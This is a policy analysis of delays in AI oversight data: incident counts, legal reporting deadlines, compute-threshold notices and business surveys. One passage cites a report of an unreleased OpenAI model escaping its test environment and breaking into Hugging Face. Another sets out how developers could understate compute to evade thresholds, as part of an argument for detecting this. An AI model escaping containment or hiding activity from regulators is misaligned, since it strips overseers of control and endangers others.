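Successive editions of Stanford's AI Index give a rough idea of how incomplete a new yearly total can be. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, using the AI Incident Database. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 for 2024, a 56.4% increase. That percentage implies about 149 incidents for 2023, 21% more than the first published figure.

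| Edition | Total for 2023 | Total for 2024 | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 123 | – | – |
| April 2025 | About 149 | 233 | – |
| April 2026 | – | 233 | 362 |

Late reports probably caused much of the increase of 26 incidents, because when editors merge duplicate records, the total falls. Some of the increase may have come from editors changing dates or splitting one record into several. The published totals do not separate any of these edits from new arrivals.

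The revision also affects the growth rate. The 56.4% increase compares a 2023 total that had an extra year to collect late reports with a 2024 total only a few months old. The first published totals for the two years, 123 and 233, give an increase of 89%. Neither figure is exactly right, since reporting habits may have changed between the two years, but comparing an earlier year's updated count with a later year's first count will usually make growth look slower than it was.

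The 2026 edition again gave 233 incidents for 2024. Stanford HAI may have reused the earlier figure, since a year of further submissions would probably have added to it, and Stanford HAI warned that totals for past years continue to change. If so, the totals for 2024 (233) and 2025 (362) were each counted about the same length of time after the year ended, which makes the 55% increase between them a fairer measure of growth than the increase published a year earlier. Both totals are probably too low. If the 2025 total grows by the same proportion as the 2023 total did, it will reach about 440.

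Yearly totals are also old by the time they reach most readers. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) gives 13 April 2026 as the publication date of the 2026 AI Index, more than three months after the end of the period it covers. Websites that republish the data add a further delay. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) was last updated on 8 April 2025, and an archived copy from March 2026 still showed the 2024 total from that update as its newest.

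The AI Incident Database's roundups are more frequent, but less so than they were. Its *Blog* carried one for each month in early 2024, then one every two months, and by 2026 one every three. The roundup for May to July 2026 appeared on 11 August. If every roundup appears 11 days after the period it covers, moving from monthly to three-monthly roundups raises the average time since the end of the latest period covered from just under a month to almost two. Readers can check the website between roundups, but the roundups often reach more people. Four days after one appeared in February 2026, *The Guardian* reported that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale.

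### Legal deadlines

Because the press misses so many incidents, several governments now require AI companies to report certain ones directly. These duties are *event-triggered*, meaning that the company must report within a set time after an incident rather than on a fixed date each year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers of such models to report incidents within 72 hours.

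Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets credit. Its deadlines depend on what happened:

| Type of incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

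These deadlines are outer limits, and a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, so many providers may not yet face these deadlines in practice.

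The AI Act separately requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a draft code of practice under which companies would also send the chain of events and a root cause analysis. This analysis can take much longer than a first notice, which is a good reason to let companies send the two separately.

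Deadlines of this kind usually start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Under a 15-day limit, the lender in the example could have complied by reporting as late as 16 June, 107 days after the first wrongful rejection. A shorter deadline would have shortened the delay by less than 15 days. To learn of the problem much sooner, the regulator would need the lender to check its system's decisions more often.

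The new laws also don't cover most of the incidents in the public databases. Booth and McGregor both note that the EU and California require reports only of the most serious or safety-critical cases. A typical deepfake scam would not have to be reported, so regulators will still get much of what they know about everyday harm from the press, complaints and their own inquiries.

### When the public finds out

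Even when a developer must report an incident to a regulator by a deadline, the public may learn of it much later. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries that combine and anonymize the reports, starting in January 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If a developer reported an incident in mid-January 2026 and the first summary appears at the start of January 2027, the public will learn of it more than 11 months after the regulator did, and only in anonymized form.

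If incidents are spread evenly over the year and each summary appears as soon as the year ends, the average wait will be about six months. Even then, readers may not know which company or model was involved. The company's customers could not use such a summary to decide whether to stop using its product, and other developers might learn too little to check their own systems for the same fault.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing the details of a security weakness before a developer has fixed it could help attackers, and companies may report more candidly if they do not expect immediate publicity. But neither reason requires the state to wait a year to publish the number of reports it has received. It could publish a monthly count and withhold the details, although with very few incidents even a count might identify the company.

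### Whether companies report on time

The AI laws are too new to show how well companies will meet the reporting deadlines, but late reports have been a serious problem in older systems for cars and medical devices.

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Companies originally had to report the most serious crashes within one day of receiving notice, and the agency extended this to five days in June 2025. That August it opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash.

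Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others over a longer period. It told the agency that the cause was a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A batch like this can mislead anyone who follows the monthly figures, because it looks like a sudden surge in crashes if reports are counted by the date they arrived, and raises the totals for months the agency may have thought were complete if they are counted by the date of the crash. A statistical correction based on Tesla's earlier delays would not have predicted the late reports.

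Medical devices have a longer record of incident reporting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally gives manufacturers 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction after learning of it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. The reports covered all kinds of devices, most of them unrelated to AI.

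About 71% of the reports arrived within the 30-day deadline, 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, and 9% took longer than 180 days. The remaining 15% or so had missing or invalid dates, so they couldn't be checked for lateness. Among reports with usable dates, roughly one in six missed the deadline, and two-thirds of those were at least five months late.

Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. A regulator that checks who is late could therefore make its data much more timely by dealing with a few companies. The same could be true of advanced AI, which has only a few large developers. But with so few developers, one company's faulty reporting system could also delay reports of a large share of all incidents.

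To find such companies, a regulator needs three dates for every report: when the incident happened, when the company became aware of it and when the report arrived. A long gap between the first two indicates slow detection, and a long gap between the last two indicates late reporting. Because the company itself supplies the date it became aware, it could appear punctual by claiming to have found out later than it did. The regulator would therefore also have to compare that date with customer complaints or internal records.

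## How late does information about computing power arrive?

A company knows about a large training run before it starts, because it has to set aside thousands of chips for months. An authority that asks about computing power could therefore learn of a new model before anyone has used it, whereas an incident report can only follow an incident. How early the authority learns depends on when the company must report and which runs count as large.

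### Why authorities ask about compute

Training compute is attractive as a guide to a model's abilities mainly because it is available unusually early. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) judged it the best measure available before deployment. Developers can estimate it while they are still planning, and outsiders can check it without seeing much of a company's confidential design. It also tracks cost, so rules based on it fall mainly on companies with a lot of money.

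There are two common ways to calculate how much computing power a run uses. One multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they achieve in practice. For example, if a developer runs 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, and each achieves 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run uses about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

The other method multiplies the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) by the number of pieces of text it learns from, and by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

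Authorities mostly use figures on computing power in thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule under which companies face more scrutiny if a quantity, such as training compute, is above a set value.

Supervisors can learn almost nothing about a model's deployment from its training compute. The figure is the same whether ten people or a hundred million use the model, and it does not show which banks or hospitals have installed it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposed a duty based on *inference*, the computing a model does when it answers users. More inference can also make a model more capable without adding to its training total. Fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones can do the same, and may keep a powerful model below the threshold.

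Figures on chip clusters have a similar limit, since they show what a company could train but not what it is training. A financial supervisor with perfect compute data would still have to survey firms to find out how they use AI.

### The quarterly notices proposed in the United States

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, proposed requiring regular reports on compute, after a pilot survey earlier that year. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the reports as a way to keep pace with AI.

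The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) covered two activities:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring or building a cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between its machines

The second threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips. xAI's Memphis cluster was the first to reach that size, in July 2024. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

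Companies would have sent notices on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, about two weeks after the end of each quarter. If the notices had covered only the quarter just ended, the bureau would have waited 104 days to learn of a run started on 1 January and 15 days to learn of one started on 31 March. The average delay would have been about 60 days.

At 40% of its top speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold needs 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company that started using one on 1 January could finish three runs of that size before 15 April, 104 days later.

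Under the proposal, each notice would also have covered the company's plans for the next six months, which would have reduced this delay. If a company knew on 15 July that it would start a run on 1 January, it would have told the bureau 170 days in advance. If it made the plan in November, its next notice would have been due on 15 January, two weeks after the start.

The text does not specify whether the January notice had to include a run begun in the first two weeks of January. But a run lasting several months would still be under way, so it would presumably count among the activities of the next six months. The full 104-day delay would then apply only to short, unplanned runs, which are unlikely at this scale.

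Details would have taken longer, because the company would have had 30 days to answer the questions the bureau sent after each notice. These questions would have covered security, who held the trained model, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Suppose a company finished testing a model on 20 May, just after answering the April questions. Its next notice would be due on 15 July. Even if the bureau sent its questions that day, the answers would not be due until 14 August, 86 days after the tests ended.

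Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, objected to this gap on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He warned that important developments could happen within days, between quarterly reports, and asked that companies report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovering them. This would have added a reporting duty triggered by events to the fixed dates, which makes sense because companies can plan training runs months ahead but can't predict when they will discover an unforeseen capability.

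Once a company had reported an activity, the proposal would have required it to send a confirmation for any of the next seven quarters in which it had nothing further to report. The bureau could then have distinguished a company with no large runs from one that had forgotten to report.

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, and the department never made the rule final, so none of this took effect. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that in March 2026 the department also withdrew a planned rule on AI chip exports. The draft tied export licences to planned computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Licence applications could therefore have given officials some advance information about large clusters abroad.

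State laws now use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, California's SB 53 counts later rounds of training toward a model's total compute, and the new Illinois law mentions development as well as deployment. But the main disclosure duties still start at deployment. The laws cover training only indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and yearly outside audits, so a state may first learn of a model when the public does.

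### The European Union's two-week notice

The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses *systemic risk*, and imposes extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The Act would cover the 20,000-chip run described earlier, which would have stayed below both US thresholds.

As of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 52* required a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it would. The 20,000-chip run would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 15 days, so even a provider that had not foreseen this would have to notify the Commission by about day 29.

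In practice, providers should know much earlier. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which point out that developers allocate compute before a large run, so they can forecast its total.

Exactly when a forecast becomes knowledge is less clear. Erben and colleagues traced how a developer's certainty grows. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how much computing capacity it will have, but the model's design is still uncertain. Experiments two to six weeks before training give better estimates. A few days to two weeks before training, the developer commits its chips to a final design, and the study recommends treating this as the point when the forecast becomes knowledge.

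A notice sent on the last permitted day would then arrive between the first day of training and almost two weeks into it. But according to the study's summary, the final decision on compute comes three to four weeks before training, which would move the deadline to one or two weeks before training starts. The difference matters if the Commission wants to ask questions before the developer has spent most of the money.

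The table compares the two systems as if the US rule had taken effect, for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations that starts on 1 January. It assumes the company knows the size of the run as soon as it settles the plan.

| Company settles its plan | First US notice | EU deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 15 October, 78 days before the start | 15 August, 139 days before |
| 1 November | 15 January, 14 days after the start | 15 November, 47 days before |
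| 15 December | 15 January, 14 days after the start | 29 December, 3 days before |

The European deadline runs from the company's decision, so the delay doesn't depend on the date of the decision. But the company itself judges when it knew, which leaves more room for argument than a fixed date would.

An early notice also contains little about risk, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore suggested three submissions: when the developer has allocated the compute, after training, and when the model is final. The first would give the Commission time to assign staff and prepare its tests.

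### How the notice has worked since August 2025

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers send notices through a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to fine late providers only since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission reported that its AI Office had received information during that year and held technical discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. It did not say how many notices had arrived, or how long before or after the start of training they came. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether providers usually notify the Commission before a training run, as the guidelines imply, or closer to release.

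The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Huxiu put the number of recipients at more than 30. The office can use these requests to ask for information that a compute notice leaves out, but it received some of this information a year or more after the duties began.

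Some models may be missing from the notices. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use could also argue that it has no duty to report it, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

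Huxiu linked this gap to an incident in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Commission could have learned that such a model was coming from a notice triggered by planned compute, but only if the law covered the model at that stage.

The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. If the list included the dates of each notice and release, researchers could measure how much warning the notices give. The dates would also help settle the complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October.

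### Energy reports and outside estimates

A 2024 EU regulation also requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use for each calendar year by 15 May of the next. The newest data are therefore four and a half months old when they are due and sixteen and a half months old just before the next deadline, with an average age of ten and a half months.

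Even a prompt energy report would be a poor substitute for a compute notice. A yearly total for a whole site mixes AI with ordinary computing and cannot show when a 100-day training run began. About 75% of data centres are also outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so much of the relevant training happens there. The energy figures are more useful for planning electricity supply than for supervising models.

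Researchers outside government make their own estimates of compute. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable models. These researchers use the same formulas as developers but have to find the inputs in technical papers, company announcements and news reports. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so some inputs are guesses.

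An estimate of the computing power used to train an individual model usually has to wait until the model is released. If training took 100 days and the developer released the model as soon as it ended, an estimate made that day would still come 100 days after training began. Testing before release would add weeks or months. An estimate based on benchmark scores also has to wait for release unless the developer shares the scores earlier.

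Outsiders can often find out about clusters sooner, because a building with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide and companies like to announce them. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Satellite images and energy data can reveal other clusters. This evidence may appear before training starts, though it can only suggest how large a future run could be.

When researchers have to guess some of the inputs, the two formulas still usually agree to within a factor of two. That is enough to tell a very large model from a small one, but it is a wide margin for a model near a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time for frontier training compute at about six months, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by about six months of growth.

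Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold are much less certain. Using Epoch AI's data, Erben and colleagues predicted the cumulative number above 10²⁵ operations at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their ranges ran from a low of 25 models to a high of 2,007. A regulator could not plan its staffing from these forecasts, which is a good argument for requiring notices even if outside estimates are free.

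### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold can become outdated even if every notice arrives on time. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest run reaches today will be a tenth of the largest run's compute in 17 to 20 months. By then, many models behind the frontier will have passed it, and the authority will spend more of its time on them.

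This was already a concern in 2025, when the study recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ operations to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If growth continued at the same rate, the change would keep the threshold current for only about another year and a half. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act allows the Commission to update the threshold but has no formula for doing so. *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ in September 2026.

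Improvements in training methods, however, let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable. Raising the threshold to limit the number of notices would leave out more of these models. The Commission can individually designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would have to learn about the model other than through a notice.

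The right adjustment depends on what the threshold is for. An authority that wants early warning of the most advanced models should raise it as training runs grow, but an authority that wants to know about every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to lower it and would receive far more notices. Erben and colleagues prefer the first aim because regulators have limited staff and can deal with smaller models through other rules.

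One option considered was to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but only when the authority learned of a larger run. If the authority's information is six months old and the largest run's compute has doubled in that time, the threshold will really be a twentieth of the largest run. Companies could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a run.

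The study also suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year and allowing for compute to double between reviews. For the longer term, it leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, though it accepts that developers would find the threshold harder to predict. A threshold in dollars would not avoid the problem. Computing becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so a fixed sum buys more operations over time, but training runs grow much faster.

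Proposals for international agreements differ even more about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight of them. Four would ban training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. That thousandfold range equals more than four years of growth in training compute at recent rates.

### Checking declared and undeclared runs

A notice that arrives on time is of little use if its compute figure is wrong. A company might report less compute than it used, or not report a run at all. None of the systems compared in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* has an independent technical way to detect either.

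For declared training runs, Erben and colleagues recommend asking providers for two estimates of the computing power used, one based on the chips and one on the model's parameters and data. A more than tenfold difference between them would be evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity used in training, if the provider had detailed enough records.

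These comparisons take little work, and the Commission already has the power to request the documents. They would catch careless mistakes and crude understatement, but a company that falsified all its figures consistently could pass. Small understatements are also hard to detect, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that used 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations could declare half that amount and fall below the EU threshold.

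Cloud companies could provide a more independent check, because they record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A regulator could use these records to calculate the most compute the customer could have used. But a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, or use its own data centre. Since most data centres are outside Europe, the Commission would often need help from another government.

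To find an undeclared training run, supervisors first need to know who could have carried it out. The study suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering, and keeping a map of large clusters and their owners. Chip makers could report large sales. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would also deserve a closer look, though it might simply have been trained more efficiently.

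Most of this evidence arrives after the notice it is meant to check. Records of chip and electricity use accumulate during training, and benchmark scores come afterwards. The Commission could therefore receive an accurate plan before a training run but wait months to confirm that the company followed it. Chips that log their own activity could shorten the wait, but the study found that the necessary technology did not yet exist.

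Employees may be the quickest source of information about an undeclared run, because some of them know about it from the start. The study recommended protected channels for them to report violations, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool.

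## How far does an old picture mislead when AI changes within months?

Survey results, incident records and compute notices can reach a supervisor months after the events they describe. The harm from this delay depends on how fast AI changes, and some aspects of AI change much faster than others.

### How fast AI is changing

Surveys that ask similar questions at two dates give the best evidence. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 16% of businesses said in early 2025 that they were using AI. The share was 32% in the second round of interviews, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Use doubled in about 11 months, measured between the midpoints of the two rounds.

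The Office for National Statistics (ONS) measured slower growth. In its survey, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, doubling every 21 months on average. The two surveys give roughly similar figures for 2026 but not for early 2025. If the ONS series rose as steadily as the ONS describes, between 21% and 25% of these businesses were using AI by March 2025, well above DSIT's 16%. Part of the gap may exist because the ONS figure leaves out the smallest businesses, which use AI less. Businesses may also have understood "using AI" more broadly in 2026 than a year earlier.

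UK financial firms have come to rely more on outside suppliers for AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, compared the last two editions of the Bank of England and FCA survey. In 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material (very important to the business), up from 35% in 2024. Their share of all AI systems rose from 17% in 2022 to 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026.

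Wraight's figures also imply that the total number of systems grew quickly. High-materiality systems fell from 16% of the total in 2024 to 7% in 2026, yet their number rose, so the total must have grown to at least 2.3 times its earlier size. The 2026 survey had 66% more respondents, so the increase per respondent was smaller, but still at least 38% if both totals cover all respondents.

AI's abilities have changed faster than its use. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that one of its models scored 41.3%. That is more than 16 times the earlier score, equivalent to doubling about every three months.

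Businesses take time to adopt new AI abilities. Of the businesses in DSIT's first wave that had deployed AI, 71% had considered it for about a year beforehand. A supervisor can therefore expect their use of AI to change more slowly than test scores. But a system already in use may change without that delay, because its supplier can replace the underlying model at any time.

### How large the error becomes

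If the number of AI systems doubles every *d* months, it doubles *a/d* times in *a* months, so a count made *a* months ago is 2^(−a/d) of the present number. For example, if a supervisor counted 100 systems a year ago and the number doubles every year, there are now 200, twice the old count.

The table gives the percentage by which old data understate the present count. A doubling time of six months roughly matches frontier training compute, 12 months is close to the rate in the UK government survey, and 21 months is the ONS average. The ages of 3, 15 and 27 months are the lowest, average and highest for the two-yearly survey described earlier.

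| Doubling time | 3 months old | 6 months old | 15 months old | 27 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 82% | 96% |
| 12 months | 16% | 29% | 58% | 79% |
| 21 months | 9% | 18% | 39% | 59% |

If the true count doubles every year, it is about 2.4 times the published one when the data are 15 months old and almost five times when they are 27 months old. The percentage by which the published count is too low grows fastest while the data are new, rising from zero to 16% in the first three months but only from 75% to 79% in the last three. The average error over the two-year cycle is therefore 55%, slightly less than the 58% error at the average age of 15 months.

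DSIT's first wave had an error of about this size as soon as it came out. The full version, *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026), is dated January 2026, the month in which interviewers began the second wave. At the pace measured between the two waves, nearly 30% of businesses were using AI by then, but the report's figure was 16%, little more than half the likely true one.

ASIC's review of Australian financial firms allows a rougher check. It counted 624 AI uses in December 2023, with about 500 in operation and 125 in development. Of all the uses, 57% were less than two years old or still in development. This implies that firms had introduced about 230 of the 500 in the previous two years, so the number in operation had nearly doubled. The true growth was probably slower, because ASIC did not count systems that firms had already retired. If the same growth continued, the count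 of uses in operation was about 23% too low when ASIC published it ten months later. If firms had only finished the 125 systems they were developing, it would have been 20% too low.

All these estimates assume that growth has continued at a constant rate. A supervisor cannot know whether it has without newer data, so the formula is better for judging how wrong an old figure might be than for replacing it.

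### Why a percentage near its ceiling behaves differently

The doubling formula works for counts and small percentages but not for large percentages, because a share of 75% cannot double. The share of UK financial firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, according to DIGIT. It rose 17 percentage points in the first two years and 11 in the next two, which looks like a slowdown.

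The ratio of firms using AI to firms without it roughly doubled every two years, from 1.4 in 2022 to 3 in 2024 and 6.1 in 2026. These ratios are approximate because the respondents changed between editions. When such a ratio doubles, a 5% share of users rises to almost 10%, a 50% share to 67%, and a 90% share to just under 95%. An old percentage is therefore off by the most percentage points when roughly half of firms have adopted the technology.

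Just before the 2026 edition appeared, the newest published share of firms using AI was still 75%, only about an eighth below the true share of about 86%. But the number of AI systems had more than doubled, so a supervisor relying on the old figures would have greatly underestimated how much AI those firms were using. The old figures were also a poor guide to the share of firms without AI, which was about 14% rather than the published 25%.

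The same may now happen with AI agents. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% already had agents, so that figure has little room to rise. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with limited human involvement. That share could double several times before the next edition, so it may become outdated much sooner than the 80% figure.

### Missing categories

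An old snapshot can mislead even when its headline percentage is about right. It can leave out a kind of AI that nobody asked about, reveal a trend late or suggest a false one, and keep a supervisor focused on last year's risk.

Agents became important to financial supervisors quickly. In DSIT's first wave, 7% of businesses using AI had agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance finished its survey in January 2026 and found that 52% of the financial firms that responded were adopting agentic AI, although more than half of those were still piloting it. The surveys covered very different businesses, so the difference between these percentages doesn't measure growth. But an authority designing a questionnaire in 2024 could reasonably have left agents out, as the UK authorities did with generative AI in 2022.

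Changes in categories also make editions harder to compare. In its 2024 summary, the Bank of England reported that foundation models, large models that firms can adapt to many tasks, made up 17% of AI uses. In the 2026 edition, generative AI accounted for 56% of systems. The two categories overlap heavily but are not identical, so we cannot tell exactly how much use grew.

A new survey question can measure something earlier ones missed, but its first results can't show change over time. The ONS recently began asking how extensively businesses use AI, and found that only 10% of those using it did so extensively. It had no earlier figure, so it could not tell whether this share was rising. It had tracked the average number of AI technologies per business, which rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years, but that measure would miss a business that gave a single AI tool to all its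 staff.

A supervisor could survey businesses every month and still miss the AI tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology in each business and warned that its survey would not reveal these tools, known as shadow AI. The ONS found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it.

### Late and false trends

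The British Chambers of Commerce, a business group, has surveyed firms about AI every year since 2023. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports that the share using AI was 23% in 2023, 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Anyone who extended the trend in 2024 would have expected 29% in 2026, and anyone who extended the latest year's rise in 2025 would have expected 45%.

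A survey has to be run at least twice to show that something is growing, and three times to show that growth is speeding up. Three editions span two years if the survey is yearly and four years if it runs every two years. Four years is longer than ChatGPT had existed when the Bank and the FCA published their 2026 survey. Supervisors who wait for a survey to confirm that growth is speeding up will usually find out some time after the faster growth began.

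Asking firms about their plans could give an earlier warning, but it has worked unevenly. In DSIT's first wave, 5% of businesses planned to adopt AI and 80% neither used it nor planned to. If every business with a plan had carried it out, 21% would have been using AI, but a year later the share was 32%. Many businesses seem to have adopted AI without having planned to a year earlier. Plans were a better guide in UK finance, where 75% of firms used AI in 2024 and another 10% planned to within three years. About two years later, 86% were using it.

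The way a trend is calculated can also make it misleading. Firms had more high-materiality systems than before, but these fell from 16% to 7% of the total because firms added less important ones even faster. The percentage alone could suggest that firms were using AI less for important work. Late incident reports can produce a similar false decline in the newest months, and a more recent survey would not prevent either mistake.

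### Attention to last year's risk

A survey of AI risks can go out of date soon after it ends. The Cambridge Centre finished its survey before Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, so nobody who answered it knew about the release. Cybersecurity experts saw Mythos as a significant challenge for banks and their older computer systems, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

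| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | The Cambridge Centre surveys firms and authorities |
| April 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos, and regulators ask banks how well prepared they are |
| 28 April 2026 | The Cambridge Centre publishes its results, with a discussion of Mythos |
| 31 July 2026 | The UK survey of financial firms closes |
| 26 October 2026 | The Bank of England and the FCA publish the UK results |
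| November 2026 | The press reports new UK practices on AI and cyber risk |

In the Cambridge survey, 74% of financial firms and 80% of authorities cited data privacy as a risk, more than cited any other. Unreliable output from AI models came next, at 70% of both groups. Fewer cited cyber attacks using AI (50% of firms and 57% of authorities). A supervisor that used this ranking to plan its inspections in May would have put privacy first, although by then many regulators were more urgently concerned with whether banks could withstand attacks.

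The UK survey, which closed after the release, found that 57% of respondents rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. Its respondents and questions differed from Cambridge's, so the results do not show how far Mythos changed opinion. But they are the first published figures from this survey series that could reflect the release, and they appeared more than six months after it.

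Regulators did not need either survey to learn about Mythos. Reuters reported that authorities around the world were already talking to banks about the new models when the Cambridge results came out. When a risk makes headlines, supervisors can learn of it from the news and ask firms directly. An old survey is more likely to mislead them about risks that get little publicity, such as a credit model that gradually becomes less fair.

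### Systems that change after a review

An update to an AI system can make a supervisor's findings about it out of date. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, a quarter of 48 firms in the UK said that vendors' updates to important systems always or usually went live automatically. That is only about a dozen firms, but the problem could become more common now that outside suppliers provide more than half of high-materiality systems.

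The age of a supervisor's review of an AI model is weak evidence of whether the review is still accurate. Suppose a supervisor reviewed a credit model 15 months ago and the vendor has updated it every three months since, five times in all. The review is still useful if none of the updates affected lending decisions, but it has been wrong for a year if the first one did.

The firm itself may not notice the change. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they developed themselves, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. According to DIGIT, only about half of the firms that completed the full survey monitored their systems continuously, and about half reviewed them periodically. If a supervisor asks such a firm for an up-to-date description of its system, the firm may describe the version it originally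 bought.

Holding back updates would create a different danger, because a firm that waited for a full review before every update could leave known software flaws open for longer. UK regulators have warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that exploits it (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026). It would be safer for the vendor to install urgent fixes at once and tell the firm exactly what it had changed, so that the firm could repeat the relevant tests.

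### Has old data made a decision worse?

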